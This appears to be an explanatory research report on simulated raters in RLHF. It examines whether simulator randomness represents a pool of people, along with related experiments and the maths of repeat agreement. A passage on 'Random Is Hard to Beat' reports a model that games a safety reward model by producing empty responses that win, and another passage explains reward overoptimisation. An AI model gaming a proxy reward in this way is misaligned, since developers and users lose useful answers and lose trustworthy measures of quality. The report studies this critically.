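# Simulated rater pools in place of human feedback: what their preference labels can and cannot show

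## What are simulated preference labels, and why are they used?

A simulated preference label is a program's choice between two machine-written texts, made in place of a person's. Researchers use these labels to study reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique by which companies turn a language model (a program that predicts how a text continues) into an assistant that people find useful. RLHF requires many human judgments of which of two responses is better. The people who make these judgments are called raters, and a program that stands in for them is called a simulator.

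Many simulators answer with some randomness, as people do. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) argued that this randomness mainly represents differences among raters, so that training on the labels resembles optimising for a pool of people rather than one person. Judging that claim requires knowing what a label records and what a model does with it.

### From one query to a trained model

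Suppose a parent asks a language model, "Why is the sky blue? My daughter is six." The model writes two responses. One compares sunlight to a box of crayons in which the blue crayon bounces around the most. The other correctly explains the scattering of short wavelengths. The prompt and its two responses together make a query. A rater reads both responses and picks the one about crayons, and the record of that choice is a preference label. The label shows only which response the rater picked. It doesn't show how much better that response was, or that another rater, who likes physics, would have picked the other one.

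*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the basic procedure in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect preference labels and use them to train a reward model, which gives any response a score. Finally, they optimise the language model to write responses that score well. When several raters have labelled the same responses, developers also have to combine their labels, which *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) lists as a separate step.

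The reward model is usually a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number. No rater ever supplied such a number, so the developers need a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If the two responses have scores r₁ and r₂, the chance that a label favours the first response, its choice probability, is

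P = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂))).

If the crayons score 2.07 and the physics paragraph 1.00, the gap is 1.07, exp(−1.07) is about 0.343, and P is 1/1.343, or about 0.745. The rule predicts that about three in four labels will favour the crayons. Scores of 50.07 and 49.00 would give the same prediction, because only the gap enters the formula. A gap of zero gives 0.5 and a gap of 3 gives about 0.95. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares the rule to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' points predicts how often one beats the other.

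Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded labels as probable as possible. The penalty for each label is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. With a gap of 1.07, the penalty is 0.29 for a label favouring the crayons and 1.36 for one favouring the physics paragraph, so a surprising label changes the scores much more than an expected one. If the labels split three to one, training moves the gap towards the logarithm of 3, about 1.10. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes this procedure as logistic regression on score differences and warns that the result is a proxy inferred from comparisons, not an absolute measure of quality.

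One of two common ways to use the finished reward model is reinforcement learning. The language model writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring text more likely. The reward is only a proxy, so optimising for it too strongly can make the responses worse by the raters' own standard, a failure called overoptimisation. To limit this, developers often add a penalty for moving far from the starting model.

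Best-of-n selection leaves the language model unchanged. The model writes n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. Dwaracherla and colleagues chose this method, with n set to 100, because it needs less computation than reinforcement learning and has fewer settings to tune. The choice of n serves the same purpose as the penalty: a small n keeps the output close to the original model, and a large n follows the reward more closely. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the distance from the original model exactly, as a Kullback–Leibler divergence of ln n − (n − 1)/n. This divergence is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. It is about 3.6 for 100 responses and only about 5.9 for 1,000, so each further step away from the original model takes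 many more samples than the last.

Some methods, such as the well-known direct preference optimisation, skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the labels. Researchers commonly report the success of either kind of method as a win rate, which is the average chance that the trained model's response is preferred to a reference model's.

### Why researchers replace people

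The most obvious reason to use simulated labels is that they cost less than human ones. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) paid $6 for 1,000 simulated labels and put the price of human labels at fifty times that, or 30 cents each. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) compared four learning methods using 200,000 training prompts, with one simulated label for each. At 30 cents a label, one full run of one method with human raters would cost $60,000. The team also developed its methods by trial and error, so human labels for the discarded versions would have added to the cost.

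Most of those labels are necessary, because a single label gives little information about a choice probability. Distinguishing a choice probability of 0.55 from an even split, with the customary margin of two standard errors, takes about 400 independent labels on that one query. Gao and colleagues point out that small effects and repeated measurements increase the number required.

People are also slow. Contractors hired by Christiano and colleagues needed three to five seconds to compare two video clips, each a second or two long, and comparing two long written answers takes longer. The delay matters most when a method learns while labels are still being collected. The pipeline of Asghari and colleagues handles prompts in batches of 64 and lets a method update after each batch, so the method must wait for labels more than 3,000 times in a row.

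Simulated raters also make it easier to repeat an experiment. PRISM, a dataset of conversations with language models, records the preferences of 1,500 people in 75 countries. Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) observe in *PERSONA* that these data are good evidence about those people but hard to use for testing new methods, because a researcher who trains another model later cannot easily show its responses to the same participants under the same conditions. A simulator stays available, and two laboratories can use the same one.

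The last reason is that researchers can check results against a simulator's true scores, which they can't do with a human rater. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for learning from preferences, generates labels from a known reward function, hides that function from the learner, and then uses it to measure how well the learner did. Simulators of language-model raters offer a similar convenience. Dwaracherla and colleagues calculate win rates from choice probabilities read directly from their simulator, which avoids the noise of counting individual choices. Both measurements use the simulator's own preferences as the standard, so a method's success on them does not show that it would win with people.

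### Three uses of machine-made labels

Programs now produce preference labels for three purposes, and what counts as a good label differs between them.

Some simulated preference labels are used to train models that a developer plans to release. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a family of reward models, language models labelled pairs of responses. They followed nearly the same guideline as the human annotators, with up to eight worked examples in the prompt. According to *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026), developers also use synthetic populations, which are language models told to answer as particular kinds of people, to supply preferences that used to come from human respondents. For this purpose, a label is good if it leads to a good model, so it is an advantage if the language model judges better than an average human rater.

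Other simulated labels are used to evaluate finished models. Lambert lists AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and WildBench as tests that use a language model as the judge. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) tests the judges themselves. It ranks long research reports by scores from language models, then checks whether other models reproduce the ranking. This could be circular, but the paper reports that only one of the 19 models evaluated helped make the labels, and that people verified every label. The other 18 are therefore not marking their own work. Models from different companies may still share a bias, and the benchmark relies on the human check to catch it.

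The remaining purpose, which the rest of this report covers, is to stand in for people while researchers compare learning methods. Dubois and colleagues state that they use simulated data to find out which algorithms and settings work, and then apply those to labels from real people, rather than to train a good model on the simulated data itself. For this purpose, a good label resembles a human one, faults included, so a simulator that judges more consistently than people do is a worse stand-in.

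Lambert notes that people who use a language model as a judge often set its sampling temperature, which controls how random its output is, to zero so that the ratings vary less. This is sensible when the ratings are used to score models. Dubois and colleagues instead add variation to their simulator deliberately, because they see it as part of what makes learning from people hard.

### Scripted teachers

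Simulated preference labels are older than chat assistants. Christiano and colleagues trained programs to play Atari games and control simulated robots using comparisons of short clips. Some comparisons came from human raters, and others came from a script that always preferred the clip with the higher reward in the underlying task. When they fitted rewards to the labels, they assumed a 10% chance that a rater had answered at random, reasoning that people, unlike the script, make mistakes even when one clip is clearly better.

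A follow-up, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), compared human and scripted labels in each game. Results were similar in most games. Human labels did better only in Beamrider, and clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, partly because raters tried to coach the learner. They rewarded moves that looked like steps in the right direction, and it learned the wrong goal. Testing with only error-free scripted labels would not have revealed this problem.

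Lee and colleagues responded by building faults into their scripted teachers. These teachers follow the Bradley–Terry rule, with the scores multiplied by a constant, β. At β = 0 the teacher chooses at random, and as β grows it approaches perfect consistency. Other settings make a teacher reverse 10% of its labels, give more weight to the end of a clip, skip a pair in which neither clip is good, or declare a tie. The team changed one setting at a time to isolate its effect. Both learning methods they tested coped fairly well with skips and ties but often did badly when some labels were wrong.

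Xue, An and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences*, simulated a pool of raters instead of one faulty teacher. For each task they generated 100 annotators, drew a separate β, error rate (up to 20%), degree of short-sightedness and tie threshold for each, and picked one annotator at random whenever the learner needed a label. All 100 annotators compute their labels from the same true reward. Almost all the differences between them are therefore in how well they judge, whereas the parent and the physics enthusiast want different things.

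### Four kinds of simulator

For language models there is no game score to consult, and researchers have settled on four main substitutes.

A gold reward model is a fixed reward model that experimenters treat as the true preference. Gao and colleagues always give the label to the response it scores higher, so repeating a query gives the same label. They also tried drawing labels at random, but the results were noisier. Experimenters generally make the gold model much larger than the reward model that learns from it. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that this is meant to imitate human preferences too complex for the learner to capture. The larger model is harder to copy, but unlike a crowd of people, it still gives each response a single score.

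A sampled reward model starts from the same kind of scores, converts the gap between them into a choice probability, and draws the label at random using that probability. For the crayons and the physics paragraph, whose scores differ by 1.07, a gold model would always favour the crayons, while a sampled one would favour them about 745 times in 1,000. Dwaracherla and colleagues built their simulator this way, as did Asghari and colleagues two years later. *DxHF* (2025) uses a similar method, in which a language model rates each text for helpfulness from 0 to 1 and a β like that of the scripted teachers sets how reliably the higher-rated text is chosen.

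Several prompted language models can also act as a group of raters. Experimenters vary the instructions or the underlying model and collect a choice from each rater, as Dubois and colleagues did with 13 simulated raters. Labels for the same query can then differ because they come from different raters.

Language models can also be given personal profiles to simulate individuals. Castricato and colleagues generated 1,586 fictional people from United States census records, with ages, jobs, values and quirks, and built 317,200 pairs of responses for them. For each pair, GPT-4 wrote an answer without seeing the profile and then rewrote it to suit that person, and the dataset records the rewrite as the preferred response. *PRISM-X* (2026), a set of experiments with human and simulated users, instead uses the profiles of PRISM's real participants.

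The choice of simulator can change which method performs best. In *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran their main experiments with a deterministic reward model, then repeated the comparison with GPT-4o-mini as the rater for greater realism. With the reward model, APL, a method for selecting queries, clearly sped up learning for the smallest language model they trained. With GPT-4o-mini, APL led at first but then fell behind ordinary online training, which does not select queries. The team suggests that random feedback made the GPT-4o-mini learning curves more erratic. But GPT-4o-mini also judges by different standards from the reward model, so randomness alone may not explain the reversal.

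## Where does the claim about a pool of raters come from?

The claim comes from one appendix paragraph in which Dwaracherla and colleagues describe their simulator. Their paper is on a different subject, how to learn from fewer human labels. Developers normally send raters whatever pair of responses the language model writes, which the team called passive exploration. They wanted to know whether a program that uses earlier labels to choose its own pairs would need fewer labels. Comparing several such programs took tens of thousands of labels for each, so they used a simulator. The version published at the International Conference on Machine Learning later in 2024 contains the same paragraph.

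### The simulator

The team built the simulator on Gemini Pro, a large model in Google's Gemini family of language models, and the learner on the far smaller Gemini Nano. They turned Gemini Pro into a reward model by training the whole network on human choices from two datasets by the AI company Anthropic, one about helpful answers and one about harmless ones. The simulator is a sampled reward model, so it draws each label at random according to a Bradley–Terry choice probability.

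On response pairs held back from training, the simulator gave the human rater's choice the higher score in 75.5% of helpfulness pairs and 74.8% of harmlessness pairs. Dwaracherla and colleagues note that these rates are higher than those of the largest models in Anthropic's own paper on the data.

These accuracy figures don't show whether the simulator has the right amount of randomness. They depend only on which response scores higher, so doubling every score would leave them unchanged. But doubling would raise the choice probability for the crayon answer from 0.745 to about 0.89, and the simulator would give conflicting labels far less often. Training pushes the gaps between scores towards sizes that fit the frequencies in the human labels, but the appendix reports no check of that fit. It also gives accuracy only for Anthropic's pairs, while the responses in the experiments came from Gemini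 Nano.

### The argument, step by step

The appendix then explains why the simulator's labels vary. The argument has six steps:

1. Labels for one query can vary because raters differ from one another and because a single rater is inconsistent. The team designed the simulator to capture both. (This is a design aim.)
2. The same rater, shown the same query several times, is unlikely to give different answers. (Assumed. The appendix offers no data from people.)
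3. Differences among raters are therefore the main source of variation. (Inferred from that assumption, and introduced with the words "we believe".)
4. The simulator gives the same label twice for a query with an average probability of about 0.62, and a standard deviation of 0.14 across queries. (Measured, on the simulator.)
5. One can therefore think of the labels in a batch as coming from different raters. (An interpretation.)
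6. Training on these labels is akin to optimising for the preferences of a pool of raters rather than those of a single rater. (An analogy, which no experiment in the paper tests.)

The only measurement here is the simulator's 0.62. Coin tosses would give 0.5 and a perfectly consistent rater would give 1, so the simulator is fairly random. But one very indecisive person could produce the same figure, so it doesn't show where the randomness comes from. The claim about a pool therefore also depends on the assumption that each rater is consistent. If real people seldom contradict themselves and the simulator often does, then it must be imitating many people rather than one.

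This argument is reasonable, but the appendix doesn't supply two things it needs. The first is evidence that people are consistent, which researchers can collect by showing raters the same query twice. The second is a reason to think that the simulator's randomness reflects variation in people. A reward model gives two responses similar scores when people are split over them, but also when it hasn't learned which one people prefer. If every parent preferred the crayons for a quality the model hadn't learned to detect, the two scores would be close and the labels would split, even though the parents all agreed. The simulator's scores contradict the recorded human choice on about one held-out pair in four, and the appendix doesn't separate the pairs that people disagree on from the pairs that the model scored wrongly.

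The simulator also has no individual raters. It has one set of scores, and every label for a query comes from the same choice probability. A real physics enthusiast would prefer the technical answer on many queries, but the simulator doesn't link labels in this way. Researchers therefore couldn't use it to test a method that chooses which raters to ask as well as what to ask them.

The paper's main text nevertheless briefly treats a predicted choice probability as describing a pool of raters, calling it the chance that "a random human rater" prefers the first response. The paper's results on exploration don't depend on this interpretation, but any conclusions about people drawn from those results do.

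### A tenth of the queries

In each round of the 2024 experiment, a learner received 32 prompts. Gemini Nano wrote 100 responses to each, the learner picked two of them, and the simulator labelled the pair. The learner then updated its own reward model, a small network whose input is Gemini Nano's internal representation of the text. Gemini Nano never changed. To measure progress, the team used the learned reward model to pick the best of 100 responses to each of 2,048 new prompts, and calculated the win rate of these picks against ordinary responses from Gemini Nano.

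The learners differed in how they picked the two responses. The passive learner took two that Gemini Nano had written. Boltzmann exploration favored responses that its reward model already scored highly. Two other methods each kept an ensemble of ten small reward models and used disagreement among the models, which is unrelated to disagreement among raters, to measure how much remained to be learned about the simulator's scores. Infomax picked the pair for which the ten predictions varied most. Double Thompson sampling drew one of the ten models at random and took the response it scored highest. It then drew again until a model ranked a different response first, and sent both responses to the simulator, so it compared responses that each had some chance of being the best.

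Double Thompson sampling did best. It needed only about a tenth as many queries to match the win rate that the passive learner reached after 30,000 queries. Infomax started well but later fell far behind, which the team attributes to its seeking information whether or not it helps to find good responses. The advantage over passive exploration grew with the number of queries. From this trend, measured over only tens of thousands of interactions, Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that the advantage could reach several orders of magnitude with billions of interactions, and bring superhuman creativity forward by decades.

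The team also followed a single prompt for which the simulator picks one response 57.5% of the time. After 40,000 queries, double Thompson sampling predicted a preference for that response, while Boltzmann exploration still predicted the opposite. The paper treats this as double Thompson sampling recovering from an error and Boltzmann exploration failing to. If 57.5% describes one wavering rater, Boltzmann exploration chose the response that person likes slightly less. If it describes a pool, 425 of every 1,000 raters prefer the response Boltzmann exploration chose, and double Thompson sampling predicted the preference of a narrow majority.

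### The 2026 successor

Three of the four authors returned to the problem two years later in a larger team. Asghari and colleagues used a simulator based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, again trained on human feedback, and a learner based on Gemma, a Google model with nine billion parameters. Their prompts covered writing, coding, mathematics, science and other topics. This time the learner also updated the language model, so the responses improved as the labels came in. The baseline was offline RLHF, which collects every label on responses from the original model before any training.

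In the best new method, information-directed exploration, Gemma writes 16 responses to a prompt, and the simulator receives the pair for which the choice probabilities predicted by 100 small reward networks vary most. This is close to the infomax rule that was outperformed in 2024. Experiments by Liu and colleagues may explain why it did better this time. They found that a rule like double Thompson sampling was best when every response shown during learning counted, but that choosing pairs by uncertainty produced a better final model for the same number of labels. They suggest that the language model learns little from two responses of similarly high quality.

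Information-directed exploration used fewer than 20,000 labels to match offline RLHF trained on 200,000. Choosing informative queries accounts for only part of this gain, because a simpler method that updated the models after every batch but sent random pairs to the simulator also did much better than offline RLHF. Both methods relied on an "affirmative nudge", a small constant added to the training signal, which stopped the win rate from collapsing late in training.

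The abstract also gives a much larger figure, a 1,000-fold gain, which is a projection. The team fitted a curve to the win rates of each method:

w(n) = 1 − 0.5 (n/a)^(−b),

where n is the number of labels and a and b are constants chosen to fit the data. On the extended curves, a million labels used efficiently are worth a billion used offline. The prompts for training numbered 200,000, so the comparison extends the offline curve to 5,000 times that amount.

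The projection is also sensitive to the fitted exponents. If the two curves are set equal, the number of offline labels needed to match n efficient ones grows as n raised to the ratio of the two exponents. This ratio must be about 2.2 for the number of offline labels to rise from 200,000 at n = 20,000 to a billion at n = 1,000,000. If it were 1.8, the gain at a million labels would be about 230-fold.

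The curve also includes an assumption about the raters. As n grows, w approaches 1, so the simulator would eventually pick the trained model's response almost every time. A pool of people would do the same only if nearly everyone preferred the trained model's responses to the baseline's on nearly every prompt. That could happen if the baseline is poor enough, but it becomes less likely the more people's tastes differ. The 2026 paper doesn't discuss this. Its description of the simulator calls each label a simulated human choice and doesn't mention a pool.

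### Training and scoring with one simulator

In both studies, the same simulator labels the training pairs and provides the win rates. Asghari and colleagues also used its win rates on a separate set of 1,000 prompts to choose which version of the offline model to keep. The curves therefore show how fast each method learns this particular simulator's preferences. They measure this properly because the final scores come from new prompts, so a method can't succeed by memorising old ones. But if the simulator overrates long answers, for example, a method that picks up this bias sooner will have a higher win rate sooner.

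An extreme case appears in a study by Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*. They trained Gemma-2B, a model with two billion parameters, on labels from Beaver-7B, a reward model for safety, and used Beaver-7B again to calculate the win rate. They followed the length of 16 sample responses:

| Training step | Average length (characters) | Empty responses | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
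| 0 | 205.8 | 0 of 16 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 97.2 | 1 of 16 | not reported |
| 200 | 58.6 | 10 of 16 | not reported |
| 300 | 4.0 | 15 of 16 | not reported |
| 500 and later | 0.0 | 16 of 16 | above 0.70 |

A model that had stopped answering scored better than the model it started from on the only standard used in training. A safety model may have scored the empty responses well because they can't harm anyone.

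Both DeepMind papers argue that their simulators can be trusted because Gemini Pro is far larger than the learner, so its choices are more complex than anything the learner can represent, as human choices may also be. Asghari and colleagues add that this makes their results more likely to carry over to real people. The argument answers one objection, that the experiments would be unrealistically easy if the learner could copy the simulator exactly. Because of the difference in size, the learner can only approximate the simulator, as it would with people.

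But a larger network's preferences can be more complicated and still be wrong, and a learner that matches them will get a high win rate whether or not they are right. Beaver-7B had more than three times as many parameters as the model that scored well on it with empty responses. The difference in size between Gemini Pro and its learners is probably greater, but that doesn't correct the simulator's mistakes.

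A larger simulator also doesn't make the noise in the labels more like the noise in human labels. Gemini Pro's labels come from the same Bradley–Terry formula that the learner's reward model assumes, so the learner starts with the right formula for the noise, which it might not have with human labels. The simulator and the learner also come from the same developer, and in 2024 from the same family of models. Gemini Nano's representation of a text may therefore be better suited to predicting Gemini Pro's scores than to predicting human judgments, though neither study tests this.

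Empty or meaningless responses are less of a concern in the 2024 study, because its reward model could only choose among responses written by an unchanged Gemini Nano. The 2026 study did change the language model, but it includes an example of an improvement that readers can check without the simulator. The task is to find how far a person walked, given that walking at 14 km/h instead of 10 km/h would have taken them 20 km further. The model trained with offline RLHF answered 33.33 km and added that none of the listed options was correct. The model trained with information-directed exploration correctly answered 50 km. The team selected this single example because it was simple and extreme, so it can't show how much of the rise in win rate reflects better answers.

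### Later tests

Other groups have tested active exploration with different simulators, with mixed results. Liu and colleagues trained models to write summaries and found that their own method, SEA, needed two to five times fewer labels than passive online training. SEA also stayed ahead when GPT-4o-mini replaced the reward model as the rater, whereas APL lost its advantage after the same change. They also tested a version of the 2024 design, which keeps the language model fixed. That version stopped improving once its reward models converged, because the fixed model could not generate better responses for them to select.

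Oh and colleagues compared APL with random selection under four families of judge and found no consistent gain in win rate. When GPT-5-mini judged harmlessness for a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters, random selection had a win rate of 0.85 and APL had 0.66. APL also took about 20 times as long per round. These results show that choosing queries by uncertainty can be worse than choosing them at random. They don't refute double Thompson sampling or information-directed exploration, because the team tested no other active method and no model above seven billion parameters.

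*AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026), which cites both DeepMind studies, checks the use of a single simulator more directly. Its method requests a label from the simulator only when an ensemble of reward models disagrees about the best response, and otherwise uses the ensemble's own label. The paper measures success with the reward model that supplied the training labels, and again with AlpacaEval 2, which uses an outside language model as the judge. On a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, AERO beat SEA on both measures, scoring 15.3 to 14.2 on AlpacaEval 2. On a Llama model with one billion, AERO led according to the reward model, but the AlpacaEval 2 scores were almost level, at 11.7 and 11.5, and so did not confirm that its responses were better. AERO had still used fewer labels by then, about 27,000 compared with about 45,000 for SEA.

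AERO used a deterministic reward model as its simulator, as SEA did in its main experiments. Both adopted active exploration but dropped the randomness that the pool argument was meant to explain. AERO also discards pairs with a predicted choice probability of roughly 0.29 to 0.71, on the grounds that they are intrinsically ambiguous. This is a sensible way to save labels if the ambiguity is noise, but if it comes from a divided pool of raters, the filter removes the queries on which people disagree most.

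None of these experiments used human raters. Singhal and colleagues leave noisy or real human feedback to future work. In the two DeepMind studies, human choices entered only through the simulators' training data.

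## How is agreement on a single query measured, and what does 0.62 mean?

Dwaracherla and colleagues reported an average repeat agreement of 0.62 for their simulator. Repeat agreement is the chance that two labels drawn independently for the same query match. Very different sets of queries can produce the same average, and what we can infer about people from it depends on how well the simulator's probabilities match theirs.

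### From choice probability to repeat agreement

Suppose the simulator picks the crayon answer with probability p. Two labels match if both favour the crayons, which has probability p × p, or if both favour the physics paragraph, which has probability (1 − p) × (1 − p). Repeat agreement is the sum:

a = p² + (1 − p)².

When the choice probability p is 0.745, repeat agreement is 0.745² + 0.255² = 0.555 + 0.065 = 0.62. Repeat agreement ranges from 0.5, when both responses are equally likely to be chosen, to 1, when every label is the same. A choice probability of 0.255 also gives 0.62, so repeat agreement measures how lopsided the labels are but not which response is chosen more often.

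The formula can be rearranged as

a = (1 + (2p − 1)²) / 2,

where 2p − 1 is the first response's lead, its share of the labels minus the other's. Because the lead is squared, small leads barely register. A 60–40 split has a lead of 0.2 and a repeat agreement of 0.52, which is hard to tell from coin tossing. The query that the simulator decided one way 57.5% of the time has a repeat agreement of 0.51.

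Under the Bradley–Terry model the lead equals the hyperbolic tangent of half the gap between the two scores, a function that runs from −1 to 1, so

a = (1 + tanh²(gap/2)) / 2.

For the crayons and the physics paragraph, the gap is 1.07, the lead is 0.49, and its square is 0.24, which again gives 0.62.

Researchers who can read p from a simulator can put it straight into the formula. With human raters they have only labels, and they have to estimate a from repeated ones. If x of k labels on a query favour the first response, the share of label pairs that match is

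[x(x − 1) + (k − x)(k − x − 1)] / [k(k − 1)].

If seven of ten labels favour the crayons, 24 of the 45 possible pairs of labels match, so the estimate is 0.53. This estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions is a, even with only two labels per query. Putting the observed share, 0.7, into the original formula gives 0.58, but this shortcut is too high on average by 2p(1 − p)/k. With two labels per query and raters who are equally likely to choose either option, the shortcut averages 0.75, while the true agreement is 0.5.

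### What the average hides

If repeat agreement were 0.62 on every query, every choice probability would be about 0.745 (or 0.255, with the responses swapped). But Dwaracherla and colleagues also reported a standard deviation of 0.14 across queries, so the choice may be much closer to even on some queries than on others. Suppose the simulator chooses each response with probability 0.5 on 58% of queries, and chooses one response with probability 0.88 on the other 42%. Repeat agreement is then 0.5 on the first group and about 0.79 on the second, which gives the reported mean of 0.62 and standard deviation of 0.14.

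The two cases would describe different pools of people. In the uniform case, about three-quarters of the raters take the same side on each query, while in the mixed case the raters split evenly on most queries and nearly all agree on the rest.

The difference also changes how well any model could predict the labels. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) studies the lowest error rate a predictor can reach, which is the average of the smaller of p and 1 − p. Even a predictor with every choice probability makes this many errors, because the best it can do is predict the likelier label each time. Its accuracy is 0.745 in the uniform case and 0.58 × 0.5 + 0.42 × 0.88, or about 0.66, in the mixed case. A reward model that predicts 66% of labels correctly would therefore be about as accurate as possible in the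 mixed case, but more than eight percentage points below the maximum in the uniform case.

Four sets of queries with the same mean show the range:

| Queries | Mean repeat agreement | Standard deviation | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at p = 0.745 | 0.62 | 0 | 0.745 |
| 12% unanimous, 88% at p = 0.685 | 0.62 | 0.14 | 0.72 |
| 58% coin tosses, 42% at p = 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.14 | 0.66 |
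| 76% coin tosses, 24% unanimous | 0.62 | 0.21 | 0.62 |

The first and last rows show the extremes for a mean of 0.62. The middle rows show the extremes when the standard deviation is also 0.14. Given both reported figures, the best possible accuracy is between 0.66 and 0.72.

That range holds only if the 0.14 describes real differences between queries. Dwaracherla and colleagues don't say whether they calculated it from exact choice probabilities or estimated it from repeated draws. If they estimated it from eleven labels per query, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 0.14, even if every query had a choice probability of 0.745. They can't have used just two labels per query, because each query's agreement estimate would then be 0 or 1 and the standard deviation would be about 0.49. But if they used about ten, every query could still have the same choice probability.

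Ushio and colleagues analyse a related problem in estimating the best possible accuracy from human labels. With few labels per query, raters appear to agree more than they do, so the estimate of the lowest possible error is too low. If people are evenly split and three of them label a query, the minority share of the labels is 0 a quarter of the time and one-third otherwise. It averages 0.25, half the true value of 0.5. The bias shrinks in proportion to the number of labels on clear queries, but only in proportion to the square root of that number on the closest ones. A pool that is often evenly split therefore needs the most labels per query.

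### What moves the figure

Repeat agreement depends on the scale of the simulator's scores, which accuracy doesn't measure. Halving every score would lower repeat agreement on the crayon query from 0.62 to 0.53, and doubling them would raise it to 0.81. Sun and Shen (2024) point out in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that a reward model only needs to put responses in the right order. That is enough for best-of-n selection, but a simulator that draws random labels also needs score gaps of the right size.

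The figure also depends on how alike the two responses are. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared estimated choice probabilities in four preference datasets. In PKU, most were close to one half, so repeat agreement would be near 0.5. In Skywork, most queries had a clear favourite, so agreement would be much higher. Dwaracherla's team doesn't say which queries produced the 0.62. They might be Anthropic's pairs, random pairs from Gemini Nano, or pairs chosen by one of the exploration methods.

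These choices matter because a good exploration method changes the pairs it sends. Double Thompson sampling looks for two responses that could each be the best of 100, and two very good responses tend to score alike. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports this effect in Anthropic's reward models. Their accuracy fell as the researchers raised the minimum score that both responses in a pair had to exceed. The paper lists three causes: the scores were similar, excellent responses were scarce in the training data, and such responses are hard to judge. So as double Thompson sampling improves, its labels probably become noisier, even though the simulator never changes. A filter can have the opposite effect. AERO discards pairs with a predicted choice probability between 0.29 and 0.71, which removes every query whose predicted repeat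 agreement is below about 0.59.

The choice of queries can matter even earlier, while the simulator is being trained. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that when no set of Bradley–Terry scores fits people's preferences exactly, the best-fitting scores depend on which responses are in the training data. Suppose two-thirds of a pool prefer answer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. If the three answers appear equally often, the best fit gives them equal scores, and the simulator picks A over B half the time. If C is very rare, the best fit puts A ahead of B by nearly 0.69, and the simulator picks A about two-thirds of the time, as the pool does. Repeat agreement on A and B is 0.50 in the first case and about 0.56 in the second, even though the people and the query are the same.

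### When 0.62 would describe people

The 0.62 is most likely to hold for people if the simulator is calibrated, meaning that its choice probabilities match the frequencies of human labels. For example, across all queries where the simulator chooses the first response with probability 0.745, 74.5% of human labels should favour that response.

Ordinary training pushes a reward model towards this. *How Humans Help LLMs* states the usual assumption that p is the share of a population preferring the first response and that each label comes from one randomly drawn member. The average training penalty is then lowest when the model's choice probability equals that share. A model that reached this minimum on every query would reproduce the variation in the whole pool's labels, although it contains no individual raters. The 0.62 would then be the chance that two randomly chosen raters give the same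 label, and Dwaracherla's team could fairly describe the simulator's labels as coming from different raters. If individual raters are sometimes inconsistent, the figure also reflects that inconsistency, to an unknown extent.

Calibration alone guarantees less than this. As Ushio and colleagues note, even a model that makes the same prediction every time can be calibrated. Suppose people split evenly on half of all queries and 99 to 1 on the other half, and the simulator can't distinguish the two halves. On every query it gives one response a probability of 0.745, and on the clear queries that response is the one most people prefer. The simulator is calibrated, because 0.745 is the average of 0.5 and 0.99, but its repeat agreement is 0.62 and the people's is 0.74.

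When a calibrated simulator treats different queries as the same, its repeat agreement is lower than people's by twice the variance of the true choice probabilities among those queries. In the example, the variance is 0.245², or 0.06, which accounts for the difference of 0.12. Variance can't be negative, so if the simulator is calibrated, 0.62 is a lower limit on how often two labels from the human pool would match on the same queries.

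It is less clear whether the simulator is calibrated. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends testing reward models for calibration as well as accuracy, but Dwaracherla and colleagues report only accuracy. The closest evidence comes from *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which tested Anthropic's reward models on the data that later trained the simulator. Models trained only on the helpfulness data were very well calibrated. Models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data, as the simulator was, were slightly underconfident. People chose the higher-scoring response more often than the score gap predicted, and this kind of underconfidence lowers repeat agreement.

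Anthropic's raters also marked how strongly they preferred a response, and the researchers left out every comparison with the weakest mark. The training data therefore has a smaller share of close calls than ordinary pairs of responses do, and a simulator trained on it may be too confident about ordinary pairs.

The simulator's accuracy allows a rough check on the 0.62. If the simulator is calibrated, its accuracy of 0.755 on the helpfulness pairs means that the response it favours has an average probability of 0.755, and an average lead of 0.51 over the other response. Repeat agreement on those pairs must then be at least (1 + 0.51²)/2, or 0.63, and higher if some queries are harder than others. This is close to 0.62. But if both the 0.62 and the standard deviation of 0.14 are exact, the average probability of the favoured response can't exceed 0.72, which is well below 0.755. The likely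 explanations are that the simulator is underconfident, that the team measured the 0.62 on closer pairs than Anthropic's, or that part of the 0.14 is chance variation from repeated draws.

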